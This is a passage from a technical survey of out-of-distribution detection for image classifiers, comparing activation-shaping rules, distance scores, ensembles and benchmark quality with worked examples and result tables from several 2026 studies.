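| A | (3, 2, 1, −1, −1.5, −2.5) | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| B | (5, 2, 1, −1, −1.5, −2.5) | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| C | (3, 2, 1, −1, −1.5, −4.5) | −1 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.8 |

Images B and C each have one unit that responds more strongly than in image A, so their activation is concentrated in fewer units. SCALE gives B a larger factor than A because B's extra activation is positive, even though this concentration should give both B and C a smaller factor than A.

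This problem can explain SCALE's failures but not all of ASH's. ASH-P never computes a ratio, but its AUROC on ViT-B/16 is only 22.3%. Pruning is the more likely cause. Without the final ReLU, a strongly negative activation can be evidence for a class, because multiplying it by a negative weight raises the logit. Pruning the lowest activations discards that evidence and keeps only the large positive activations, which may be larger for unfamiliar images.

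*Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) supports this explanation. It tests VRA, which clips high activations as ReAct does but also sets activations below a lower limit to zero. In these tests, that limit was at or above the median ID activation. On ViT-B/16, VRA had an AUROC of 41.4%, against 78.7% for ReAct and 72.1% for the energy score. ReAct outperformed the energy score on nine of the ten ImageNet networks tested. Clipping large activations therefore still works on most networks with negative activations, while setting the lowest activations to zero can make OOD inputs tend to rank as more in-distribution than ID inputs.

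Such networks are common. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and eight of them allow negative activations in the penultimate layer.

### Ranked activation shift

RAS avoids both problems because it uses only the order of the activations. If two ID images have sorted activations (5, 3, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 2, 2), averaging them rank by rank gives the reference profile (4, 3, 2, 1).

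Now suppose an unfamiliar image produces the activations (2, 7, 0, 1). RAS goes from the largest activation to the smallest, changing 7 to 4, 2 to 3, 1 to 2 and 0 to 1. The final layer therefore gets (3, 4, 1, 2).

After this step, every image has the same set of activations and the same total, so its logits depend only on which units are strong and which are weak. RAS discards all information about how strongly the network responded, yet it still improves on the energy score in all eight set-ups. This fits Djurisic and colleagues' finding that pruning helped even when they replaced the surviving activations with random numbers.

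RAS has no percentile to choose and adds about 6% to the time needed to process an image. It reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.2% to 76.0%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, all the rules that Guglielmo and Masana tested left average accuracy about the same.

On the full-spectrum version of ImageNet-1K, which counts changed images of known classes as in-distribution, RAS had an average AUROC of 70.3%, compared with 66.7% for the energy score and 76.3% for ASH. On SSB-hard, the most difficult OOD collection, RAS reached 51.5%, which is close to chance.

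The benefit of RAS also depends on the score, although Guglielmo and Masana say that it brings a consistent improvement whichever score they use. In their detailed results for ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, RAS reduced the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 81.6% to 80.8%, and that of ViM, which combines the logits with a distance in feature space, from 84.3% to 82.5%.

### Lowering and raising activations separately

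To test whether suppression causes the improvement, Guglielmo and Masana split RAS into two rules. RAS-inhibit lowers activations that are above the reference value for their rank, and RAS-excite raises activations that are below it. Each rule leaves all other activations unchanged. In the four-unit example, RAS-inhibit gives (2, 4, 0, 1) and RAS-excite gives (3, 7, 1, 2).

The table shows the average change in AUROC compared with the plain energy score, in percentage points.

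| ID data | Lowering only | Raising only | Full RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet-1K | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

Raising and lowering each help on average for every ID set, so suppression is not essential. But lowering is more dependable. It improved AUROC for all 22 combinations of ID and OOD sets, although one gain was only 0.03 points. Raising and full RAS each reduced AUROC for five combinations. The benefits of the two rules also overlap, since the gain from full RAS is smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

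The energy scores for ImageNet-1K show where the improvement comes from. In the next table, spread means the standard deviation, and the OOD figures are averages over five collections. The last column is the gap between the means divided by the combined spread, √(ID spread² + OOD spread²).

| Rule | ID mean (spread) | OOD mean (spread) | Gap | Gap / combined spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 17.16 (4.38) | 12.31 (2.48) | 4.85 | 0.96 |
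| Lowering only | 16.16 (3.29) | 11.85 (1.96) | 4.31 | 1.13 |
| Raising only | 17.94 (4.03) | 13.00 (2.20) | 4.94 | 1.08 |
| Full RAS | 16.94 (3.12) | 12.55 (1.87) | 4.39 | 1.21 |

Lowering reduces the mean ID score by 0.99 and the mean OOD score by 0.47. Scores for familiar images fall about twice as much as scores for unfamiliar ones, although the usual argument for suppression is that it should affect unfamiliar images more. Full RAS also brings the two means closer together, lowering the ID mean and raising the OOD mean.

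Detection improves because the spread shrinks more than the gap. With full RAS, the gap is 9% smaller and the combined spread is 28% smaller, so the two groups of scores overlap less. If both groups followed bell curves, AUROC would be the area under the standard bell curve to the left of the value in the last column. This formula predicts an increase from 83% to 89%. The measured gain is about half as large, so the bell curves are a rough approximation.

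On CIFAR-10, lowering alone works best. Raising increases the mean OOD score by 0.77 but the mean ID score by only 0.23, so it makes unfamiliar images look more familiar. Full RAS reduces the gap between the mean scores by 36% and their combined spread by 33%, and these effects nearly cancel. AUROC falls by 2.0 points for MNIST digits and 3.0 points for SVHN house numbers but rises by 2.7 points for Textures.

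### Weaker peaks on CIFAR-10, stronger ones on ImageNet

The difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K also appears in the activations. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations and compared the averages at each rank. For CIFAR-10, the strongest activations were weaker for OOD images than for ID images, and the weakest were stronger. For ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, the reverse was true. Raising the strongest activations of OOD images on CIFAR-10 therefore removes a difference that a detector could use.

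CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 followed the CIFAR-10 pattern. All three set-ups use a ResNet-18, so Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the pattern depends more on the model than on the dataset. ImageNet-200 is the most useful comparison with ImageNet-1K because its images are a subset of ImageNet-1K and both use the same OOD collections. But the two networks also differ in their number of classes and their training, so network size may not be the only cause.

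ReAct assumes that unfamiliar images produce abnormally high activations. It helped most on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, where OOD peaks are stronger, raising AUROC by 3.1 points. On the three ResNet-18 set-ups, it changed AUROC by between −0.7 and +0.6 points.

### Peaks within a channel

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* that familiar images produce stronger peaks than unfamiliar ones, which seems to contradict ReAct's premise. The two claims are compatible because they concern different stages of the network. The peaks occur in the last convolutional layer, where each channel measures how strongly a pattern is present at every position in the image. Global pooling then averages each channel over all positions, and ReAct clips these averages, which are the penultimate activations.

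Suppose a channel covers four positions. A familiar image contains the channel's pattern in one place and produces (4, 0, 0, 0), while an unfamiliar texture weakly activates every position and produces (1, 1, 1, 1). Average pooling reduces both to 1, which removes the difference. Wan and colleagues found that, in most channels, familiar images had higher maximum activations than unfamiliar images with the same average activation. They call this the Neural Activation Prior, or NAP.

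Their score is the average over all channels of

(maximum / (mean + 1))²

The familiar image scores (4 / 2)² = 4 and the texture scores (1 / 2)² = 0.25. Another unfamiliar image might produce (2, 2, 2, 2), which has a higher mean than the familiar image but a lower maximum. A ReAct ceiling of 1.5 would clip this image's pooled activation, and its NAP score would be only 0.44, so the same image can fit the premises of both methods.

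NAP measures activations without suppressing any. Wan and colleagues combine it with existing scores by multiplying weighted powers of the two. On ImageNet-1K with MobileNetV2, adding NAP reduced average FPR95 from 62.4% to 34.1% for the energy score, from 45.0% to 31.5% for ReAct and from 35.7% to 29.9% for ASH. ReAct improved most on Textures, where FPR95 fell from 38.4% to 9.6%, but its FPR95 on Places rose from 51.6% to 53.3%.

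ViT-B/16 has no channels of this kind before its final layer, so Wan and colleagues used the largest attention weight of the class token, whose representation the classifier takes as input. An attention weight determines how much the token draws on one part of the image. Adding the largest weight to the energy score raised AUROC from 74.3% to 79.6%.

Wan and colleagues choose how much weight to give NAP by using blurred and otherwise corrupted ID images as stand-ins for OOD images. This avoids using real OOD images, but it favours detectors that reject corrupted images of known classes. Their tests do not measure how often detectors reject such images.

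### Computing SCALE's ratio from absolute values

Kim and colleagues attribute SCALE's failures to cancellation between positive and negative activations, so they compute the ratio from absolute values. In the six-unit example, image A's absolute values then total 11 and its two largest sum to 5.5, so r is 2. For images B and C, the absolute values total 13 and the two largest sum to 7.5, so r is 1.73. The scaling factors are 7.4 for A and 5.7 for B and C, which restores the order SCALE was designed to produce.

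The correction changes only the factor. The activations keep their signs when the network computes its logits, so negative evidence remains available. In networks whose activations are never negative, the ratio is unchanged.

Kim and colleagues added a second term because a single large factor hides disagreement between units. They proved that as the factor grows, the energy score approaches the largest logit, if that logit is positive and the constants are zero. In their ImageNet tests, the largest logit made up at least 99.7% of the scaled energy score on average. They therefore examined how positive and negative contributions combine to form that logit.

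If P is the sum of the contributions that raise the logit and N is the total size of those that lower it, the logit is P − N without its constant, and anti-coherence is

A = N / (P + N)

The adjusted ratio is r − λA, where A is the anti-coherence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one image has contributions of 4, 3 and −1, and another has 8, 3 and −5. Both logits are 6, but anti-coherence is 0.125 for the first and 0.3125 for the second. With r = 2 and λ = 12, the scaling factors are 1.65 and 0.17, so the logits become 9.9 and 1.0.

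This penalty is strictly inhibitory because it multiplies the activations by exp(−λA), which never exceeds 1. Unlike a ceiling, it reduces the response when units disagree about the predicted class, even if no activation is unusually large. In all the networks Kim and colleagues examined, OOD images tended to have higher anti-coherence than familiar ones.

### Results of the correction

The table gives AUROC in per cent for seven ImageNet-1K networks with negative activations. "Negatives removed" is an earlier fix that sets negative activations to zero when computing the ratio. Swin, DeiT3 and BEiTv2 are also vision transformers.

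| Network | Energy | SCALE | Negatives removed | Absolute values | Absolute values and anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 64.2 | 63.6 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 83.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 72.8 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.6 | 64.3 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 77.7 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.6 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
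| BEiTv2-B | 78.7 | 66.8 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 86.0 |

Using absolute values improves on the plain energy score for all seven networks. However, some of the large gains over SCALE come mostly from undoing harm that SCALE had caused. On BEiTv2-B, for example, this correction raises AUROC by 14.3 points compared with SCALE but by only 2.5 points compared with the energy score.

The corrected ratio still separates familiar from unfamiliar images poorly on some networks. For BEiTv2-B, its distributions for the two groups nearly coincide. For DeiT3-B, the separation looks worse than before the correction, and AUROC does not change. Kim and colleagues attribute this to irregularities in how often DeiT3-B produces very large activations.

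Anti-coherence improves AUROC on all seven networks, by 1.3 to 5.8 points, but on ViT-B/16 it also raises FPR95 from 61.1% to 63.2%. On three other ImageNet networks in the study, which have no negative activations, it adds at most 0.6 points of AUROC.

On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues' method reached 91.6%, compared with 89.6% for the energy score and 86.2% for SCALE. SCALE again did worse than the energy score, which supports Guglielmo and Masana's result for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues' method reached only 79.4%, compared with 79.5% for the energy score and 80.6% for SCALE. They suspect that the network learned less distinctive features because CIFAR-100 has few training images per class, but they did not test this.

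FPR95 values from the two studies are not directly comparable. For the energy score on ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report 64.9% and Guglielmo and Masana report 50.5%, although the AUROCs are almost equal (83.7% and 84.0%). The FPR95 values probably differ because Kim and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, while Guglielmo and Masana use OpenOOD v1.5, which sets it to catch 95% of OOD images.

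Both studies also tested AdaSCALE, which chooses SCALE's percentile separately for each image by measuring how much the activations change when the image is slightly altered. This requires an extra gradient calculation. On ViT-B/16, one version had an AUROC of 82.4% in Guglielmo and Masana's test and 78.6% in Kim and colleagues', although the two groups' results for the plain energy score differed by only 0.3 points. Differences of a point or two between scaling methods in separate papers may therefore reflect implementation choices.

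Even with both corrections, scaling does not outperform methods that measure distances in feature space on these networks. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than their method on all seven networks with negative activations, for example 86.8% against 82.9% on ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50, their method had the higher AUROC, 90.7% against 66.6%.

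## Comparison with confidence thresholds, distance scores and ensembles

Activation shaping still uses a confidence threshold, but it changes the activations before computing the score that is compared with the threshold. It often improves on the plain energy score in standard convolutional networks, but distance scores do better on many large pretrained networks, and no method is best on every dataset.

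In a paper on recognising radio transmitters by small irregularities in their signals, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, separate these steps. If **a** is the list of activations, g the shaping rule, s the score and τ the threshold, the detector follows this rule (with the sign changed so that higher means more familiar):

accept the input if s(g(**a**)) ≥ τ

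ReAct clips a network's activations before computing the score used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Without the clipping, the method is an ordinary threshold on that score. Tests of activation shaping therefore compare energy scores computed from shaped activations with scores that use no shaping.

### The rival scores

In the table, **μ**_c is the average of the training activations for class c, Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The minus signs in front of scores in the table make a higher score mean a more familiar input.

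| Method | Score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max pᵢ | Nothing extra |
| Energy | log Σ exp(zᵢ) | Nothing extra |
| Mahalanobis distance | −min over c of (**a** − **μ**_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**_c) | Class averages and a covariance matrix |
| Mahalanobis++ | The same, after dividing **a** by its length | The same |
| Nearest neighbours | −(distance from **a** to the k-th nearest training example) | Stored training features and a search |
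| Monte Carlo dropout | −(H of the average prediction − average H) | A network with dropout and repeated predictions |
| Deep ensemble | −(sum over classes of the variance between networks) | Several trained networks |

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two features vary independently around a class average of (0, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (2, 0) has a score of −4/4 = −1, while (0, 2) has a score of −4/0.25 = −16, although both points are the same Euclidean distance from the average.

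Mahalanobis++ scales each feature vector to unit length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). This can make the estimated covariance more reliable, but it also caps the distance, which would otherwise grow without limit as the features grow. An input whose original features are far from the training data may therefore still be scored as in-distribution.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) attributes some failures of nearest-neighbour scores to "hubness", where a few training examples become close neighbours of a great many other points, including OOD inputs.

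Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with different randomly chosen units switched off each time. This is a kind of gating, but the choice of units does not depend on the input. The disagreement between passes is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their entropies. If two passes give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average has an entropy of 0.693 and each pass has an entropy of 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the disagreement is zero even though the label is completely uncertain.

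A deep ensemble compares separately trained networks instead. The same two pairs of predictions would have total variances of 0.32 and zero. Neither method guarantees a warning far from the training data, because each ReLU network in an ensemble gives one class a probability near 1 far out along almost every ray. If the networks all predict the same class there, their disagreement disappears.

### Rejection by expected cost

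A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs takes no account of what mistakes cost. The classical alternative, Chow's rule, rejects an input when answering would cost more on average than rejecting. If a wrong label costs 1, a correct one costs 0 and a rejection costs c, the expected cost of answering is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the label is correct. The system should answer only if

p ≥ 1 − c

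The rewards that Kang and colleagues used lead to a similar threshold. They gave +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the probability that the label is correct, answering is worthwhile when p − 4(1 − p) is above zero, so p must exceed 0.8.

The softmax probability can serve as the probability of a correct answer only if the input belongs to a trained class. Let q be the probability that it does. Every label is wrong for an out-of-distribution input, so the probability of a correct answer is q times the softmax probability. If the softmax probability is 0.98 and q is 0.5, the probability of a correct answer is 0.49, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 should reject the input.

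The value of q also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose an input is ten times as likely to come from the OOD source as from the ID source when both are equally common. Then q is 1/11, or 0.09, and the system should reject. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, q rises to 99/109, or 0.91, and the probability of a correct answer is 0.89, so the system should accept. A gate may provide better evidence for estimating q, but someone still has to decide how to weigh wrong answers against rejections and estimate the share of inputs that will be OOD.

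### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenOOD v1.5 results for four shaping rules and a nearest-neighbour score. One of the rules, PLF, replaces each activation using a piecewise linear function. The energy figures below come from earlier tests by Xu and Yang and by Xu and colleagues under the same protocol. Each cell shows near-OOD / far-OOD AUROC in per cent. The ImageNet-1K network is a ResNet-50 and the others are ResNet-18s.

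| Method | Extra data and computation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | None | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ReAct | One setting; final layer again | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | One setting; pruning and final layer again | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
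| VRA | Three settings; final layer again | 88.9 / 92.1 | 80.6 / 81.4 | 82.2 / 93.5 | 77.8 / 94.9 |
| PLF | Seven settings; final layer again | 89.7 / 92.7 | 80.8 / 80.7 | 82.2 / 93.2 | 76.8 / 95.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | Stored training features; a search | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ID accuracy, all methods | | 95.1 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 76.2 |

The nearest-neighbour score is best on CIFAR-10 but has the lowest near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K. All four shaping rules improve on the energy score on ImageNet-1K, mostly by separating far-OOD images better. None of them improves near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded from their larger comparison of nearly 40 methods that no method always performs best.

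### Confidence combined with a residual

Yang and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies arise because each score mixes or omits useful signals. Their score, CORE, divides the penultimate activations into two parts. If **w** is the final-layer weight vector for the predicted class, the first part lies along **w** and determines that class's logit. The remainder, called the residual, is

**r** = **a** − [(**a**·**w**) / (**w**·**w**)] **w**

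For each class, CORE stores the average direction of the training images' residuals. It then measures the cosine between a new image's residual and the stored direction for its predicted class. Suppose the weights for "cat" are (1, 0, 0) and the average residual of cat images points along (0, 1, 0). Activations of (5, 2, 0) and (5, 0, 2) both give a cat logit of 5, but their cosines are 1 and 0, which suggests that only the first image is a cat.

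CORE standardizes this cosine and the energy score, each with its own ID mean and standard deviation, and adds them to get the final score. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the stored directions take up about 8 MB. CORE doesn't need to search through training examples or use a covariance matrix.

The next table gives Yang and colleagues' AUROC in per cent, with each column averaged over eight OOD sets. These figures are not comparable with those in the OpenOOD table because the dataset collections differ. WRN is a WideResNet, another convolutional network.

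| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| ReAct | 80.4 | 75.9 | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| ASH | 80.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 | 66.4 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 78.1 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 80.4 |
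| Nearest neighbours | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 | 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |

CORE has the highest average of the 17 scores in the full comparison, though it only ties with SCALE on ResNet-50. Normalising the features raises the Mahalanobis distance's average by 9.1 points. On the two transformers, both CORE and the normalised distance outperform every shaping rule.

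The nearest-neighbour result on ViT-B/16 is misleadingly low because, for ImageNet, Yang and colleagues gave every method that required training examples only about 1% of them, roughly 13 per class. With the full training set, the nearest-neighbour score rose from 44.8% to 77.8%, while CORE's rose only from 84.3% to 85.1%.

CORE's results are more convincing than the paper's explanation of why it works. The paper says that the two signals fail approximately independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the activations. But perpendicular vectors can still vary together from image to image, and the measured correlations were 0.30 and 0.40. The energy score also depends on the residual through the weights of the other classes.

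A high value of one signal can cancel a low value of the other in the sum, although they also describe it as an "or" rule that flags an input if either signal is abnormal. With normalised values of 3 and −3, for example, the sum is 0, the same as for an average familiar image. In their test, a combination closer to taking the smaller value averaged 83.8%, compared with 84.9% for the sum, so letting the signals compensate for each other seems to help.

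The residual is less useful when unfamiliar classes closely resemble the trained ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, CORE detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for the energy score alone.

### A mixture of experts, dropout and an ensemble on ResNet-18

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) compared several uncertainty methods against detectors added after training. All used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The OOD images came from SVHN, from 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, and from random noise. The table gives AUROC and ID accuracy as percentages.

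| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.9 | 82.7 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | 87.5 | 83.9 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 93.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| Mixture of five experts | 72.1 | 64.4 | 74.9 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Energy | 83.8 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 87.1 |
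| Mahalanobis | 60.7 | 57.5 | 85.6 | 67.9 | 87.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.0 | 84.9 | 99.1 | 89.7 | 87.1 |

The mixture of experts did much worse than a plain confidence threshold, but this result does not test sparse gating, because Ray's router adds up the weighted outputs of all five experts and switches none of them off. The detector used only the router's largest weight, which can be low even for a familiar image if the router divides its weight among several experts. Ray reports no result for the mixture's own softmax confidence or energy score, either of which might have worked better.

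The ensemble is best on both sets of real images, and the nearest-neighbour score has a higher average only because it detects noise so well. However, the ensemble's networks were more accurate than the one used for the added detectors (95.3% for the ensemble against 87.1%), so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the ensemble score from that of better training. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation to train and use.

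Ray's own method, GOEN, applies the Mahalanobis distance to normalised features from two layers and passes it, with two other signals, to a small network trained on ID and OOD images. It averaged 94.8%. The OOD training images included 5,000 from SVHN, which was also used for testing, though with different images. This overlap gave little advantage, since a version trained with only noise as its OOD data averaged 93.8%, against 93.7% for the matching version trained with SVHN.

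Ray also reports that a common training penalty, which pulls features of the same class closer together, reduced the average from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop may be real, since tighter clustering can remove differences that a distance score needs. But results with the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.85 points across training runs, so the evidence for such a small drop is weak.

### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

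Labeling errors in a benchmark can make a good detector score badly. If 10% of the images in an OOD set actually show classes the network was trained on, a perfect detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images will have an FPR95 of about 9.5%.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors matter. They used cleaned samples from NINCO's creators, who had drawn 400 images from each of 11 popular OOD sets and removed those containing ImageNet objects. Only 208 images from SSB-hard and 153 from Places remained. Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, with 21 detectors and took the best FPR95 for each set.

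| OOD set | Full set, FPR95 (%) | Cleaned sample, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Textures | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| Places | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| Average over 11 sets | 22.6 | 12.2 |

SSB-hard and Textures are both part of OpenOOD v1.5, so some of the detector decisions scored as errors on that benchmark may be correct. The cleaned figures are somewhat uncertain because the samples are small. They are also optimistic, since Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector for each set using the test results.

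OOD training images can also introduce error if they share categories with the OOD test images. Zhang and colleagues say this happened in the first version of OpenOOD. A detector could then learn the supposedly unknown classes during training, which turned the test into ordinary classification.

### Large pretrained networks and a harder test

Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a new OOD set from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. Two trained annotators examined each of the 2,597 using a language model's description and reverse image searches, and a third helped resolve disagreements. Of these images, 655 clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, 962 showed an ImageNet class after all, and 980 were too ambiguous to use. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet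 had labelled "electric ray".

The table gives AUROC in per cent for this set. ConvNeXtV2-L is a large convolutional network. DINOv3-7B has 6.7 billion parameters, and Rozumnyi and colleagues added only a trained final layer to it. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all classes together from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXtV2-L | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
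|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 71.8 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| Energy | 71.5 | 78.3 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 79.2 |
| ReAct | 54.5 | 76.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 79.3 |
| ASH-S | 70.4 | 56.0 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 52.1 |
| SCALE | 71.9 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 63.9 | 78.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.1 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 73.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 61.5 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 83.3 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 70.4 | 80.3 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 76.3 |
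| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 74.2 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 84.2 | 80.6 |

Relative Mahalanobis++ is the best of these scores, or within half a point of the best, on all five networks. But on DINOv2-g, another large model in the study, the energy score did better, reaching 77.0% compared with 75.4% for Relative Mahalanobis++.

Rozumnyi and colleagues call the methods that alter activations or weights the weakest group, but performance varies greatly within it. ASH-S does badly on all the larger networks, whereas ReAct stays within about two points of the energy score on every network except ResNet-50, where it lowers AUROC by 17 points. ReAct usually helps ResNet-50 on standard benchmarks. SCALE improves on the energy score for ViT-B/16 but did not in Guglielmo and Masana's tests, possibly because the two studies used different trained networks and OOD images.

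A stronger network reduces errors more on the older benchmarks than on the new set. With the best detector for each network, switching from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L lowers FPR95 from 59.4% to 16.9% on NINCO, but only from 80.2% to 65.0% on the new set. The new set contains just 655 images, but the resulting uncertainty is at most 3.9 points, much smaller than this gap.

The new set is deliberately extreme, since every image in it had already misled ImageNet's labellers and over half show close relatives of their original class. ImageNet's training images went through a similar labelling process, so they probably contain similar mistakes. If a network was trained on fish mislabelled as "electric ray", it would be reasonable for it to treat another such fish as familiar, even though the benchmark counts that fish as OOD.

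### Rankings that change with the task

The best detector on ImageNet may be a poor choice for other images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, using models that match images with text. With CLIP, every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. Replacing CLIP with another model changed which of five detectors was best in 7 of 13 test settings.

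De la Jara and colleagues trace these reversals to two properties of the logits. The "level" is the largest logit, and the "sharpness" is its lead over the average logit. The logits (5, 1, 0) and (1, −3, −4) have the same sharpness, 3, but levels of 5 and 1. Softmax confidence is the same for both because it depends only on the differences between logits. Leaving out the level hurt detection on the CUB-200 bird photographs, where softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 23%, compared with 2% for the largest logit. On ImageNet, softmax confidence did better because familiar images usually matched one class much more closely than the rest.

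Their remedy converts the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ID images and uses the lowest as the final score. An image at the 90th, 80th and 3rd percentiles therefore scores 3. Unlike CORE's sum, this rule does not let a high value on one measure offset a low value on another. With softmax confidence as the original score, average FPR95 fell from 42.6% to 30.5%.

The seven detectors did not include activation-shaping methods, but these have the same problem. In the OpenOOD table, ASH raises far-OOD AUROC by 6.2 points on ImageNet-1K but lowers it by 12.7 points on CIFAR-10.

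### Choosing settings without OOD images

Mondal and colleagues found that changing the OOD images used to tune detectors could change the detectors' ranking. In practice, nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs a system will receive, so any sample used for tuning may be unrepresentative.

The proposed procedure treats some of the trained classes as unfamiliar. For CIFAR-10, it removes between one and five classes at random and trains a new network on the rest. It then uses images from the removed classes as OOD data and searches for the settings that best separate them from the remaining classes. Repeating this with ten random choices for each number of removed classes requires training 50 networks. The detector for the original network, which was trained on all ten classes, uses the settings that work best on average.

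Tuning on held-out classes worked better than tuning on random noise in many cases, especially for rules with several settings. For VRA with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, AUROC was 74.7% after tuning on noise, 88.9% after tuning on adversarially altered images, and 91.5% after tuning on held-out classes. Tuning on noise worked better for some texture images. With ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50, VRA reached an AUROC of 96.0% on Textures after tuning on noise and 92.8% after tuning on held-out classes.

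Mondal and colleagues describe their results as generally comparable with those of detectors tuned on OpenOOD's validation images, but their figures are weaker for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones. Across five methods and four ID sets, near-OOD AUROC rose in 12 of 20 cases and far-OOD AUROC in only 4. On the two ImageNet sets, far-OOD AUROC fell for every method, by up to 3.4 points. Held-out classes come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so they are good stand-ins for near-OOD images but not for images of a very different kind. OpenOOD's validation images also have an advantage on far-OOD tests because they come from a collection that supplies far-OOD test images.

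The main drawback is having to train many networks, 30 of them for ImageNet-1K. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that this could be too expensive for large language models.

### Unusual features, uncertain labels and unknown classes

A more basic objection to all these scores is that they don't measure whether an input belongs to one of the trained classes. Logit scores measure how strongly or clearly the network's output favors a label, and distance scores measure how unusual the features are. For a network trained on cats and dogs, a blurred animal that could be either has an uncertain label, and a rare breed of dog may have unusual features, but both belong to trained classes. A truck belongs to neither class, but both kinds of score may miss it if the network gives it the same features as a familiar cat.

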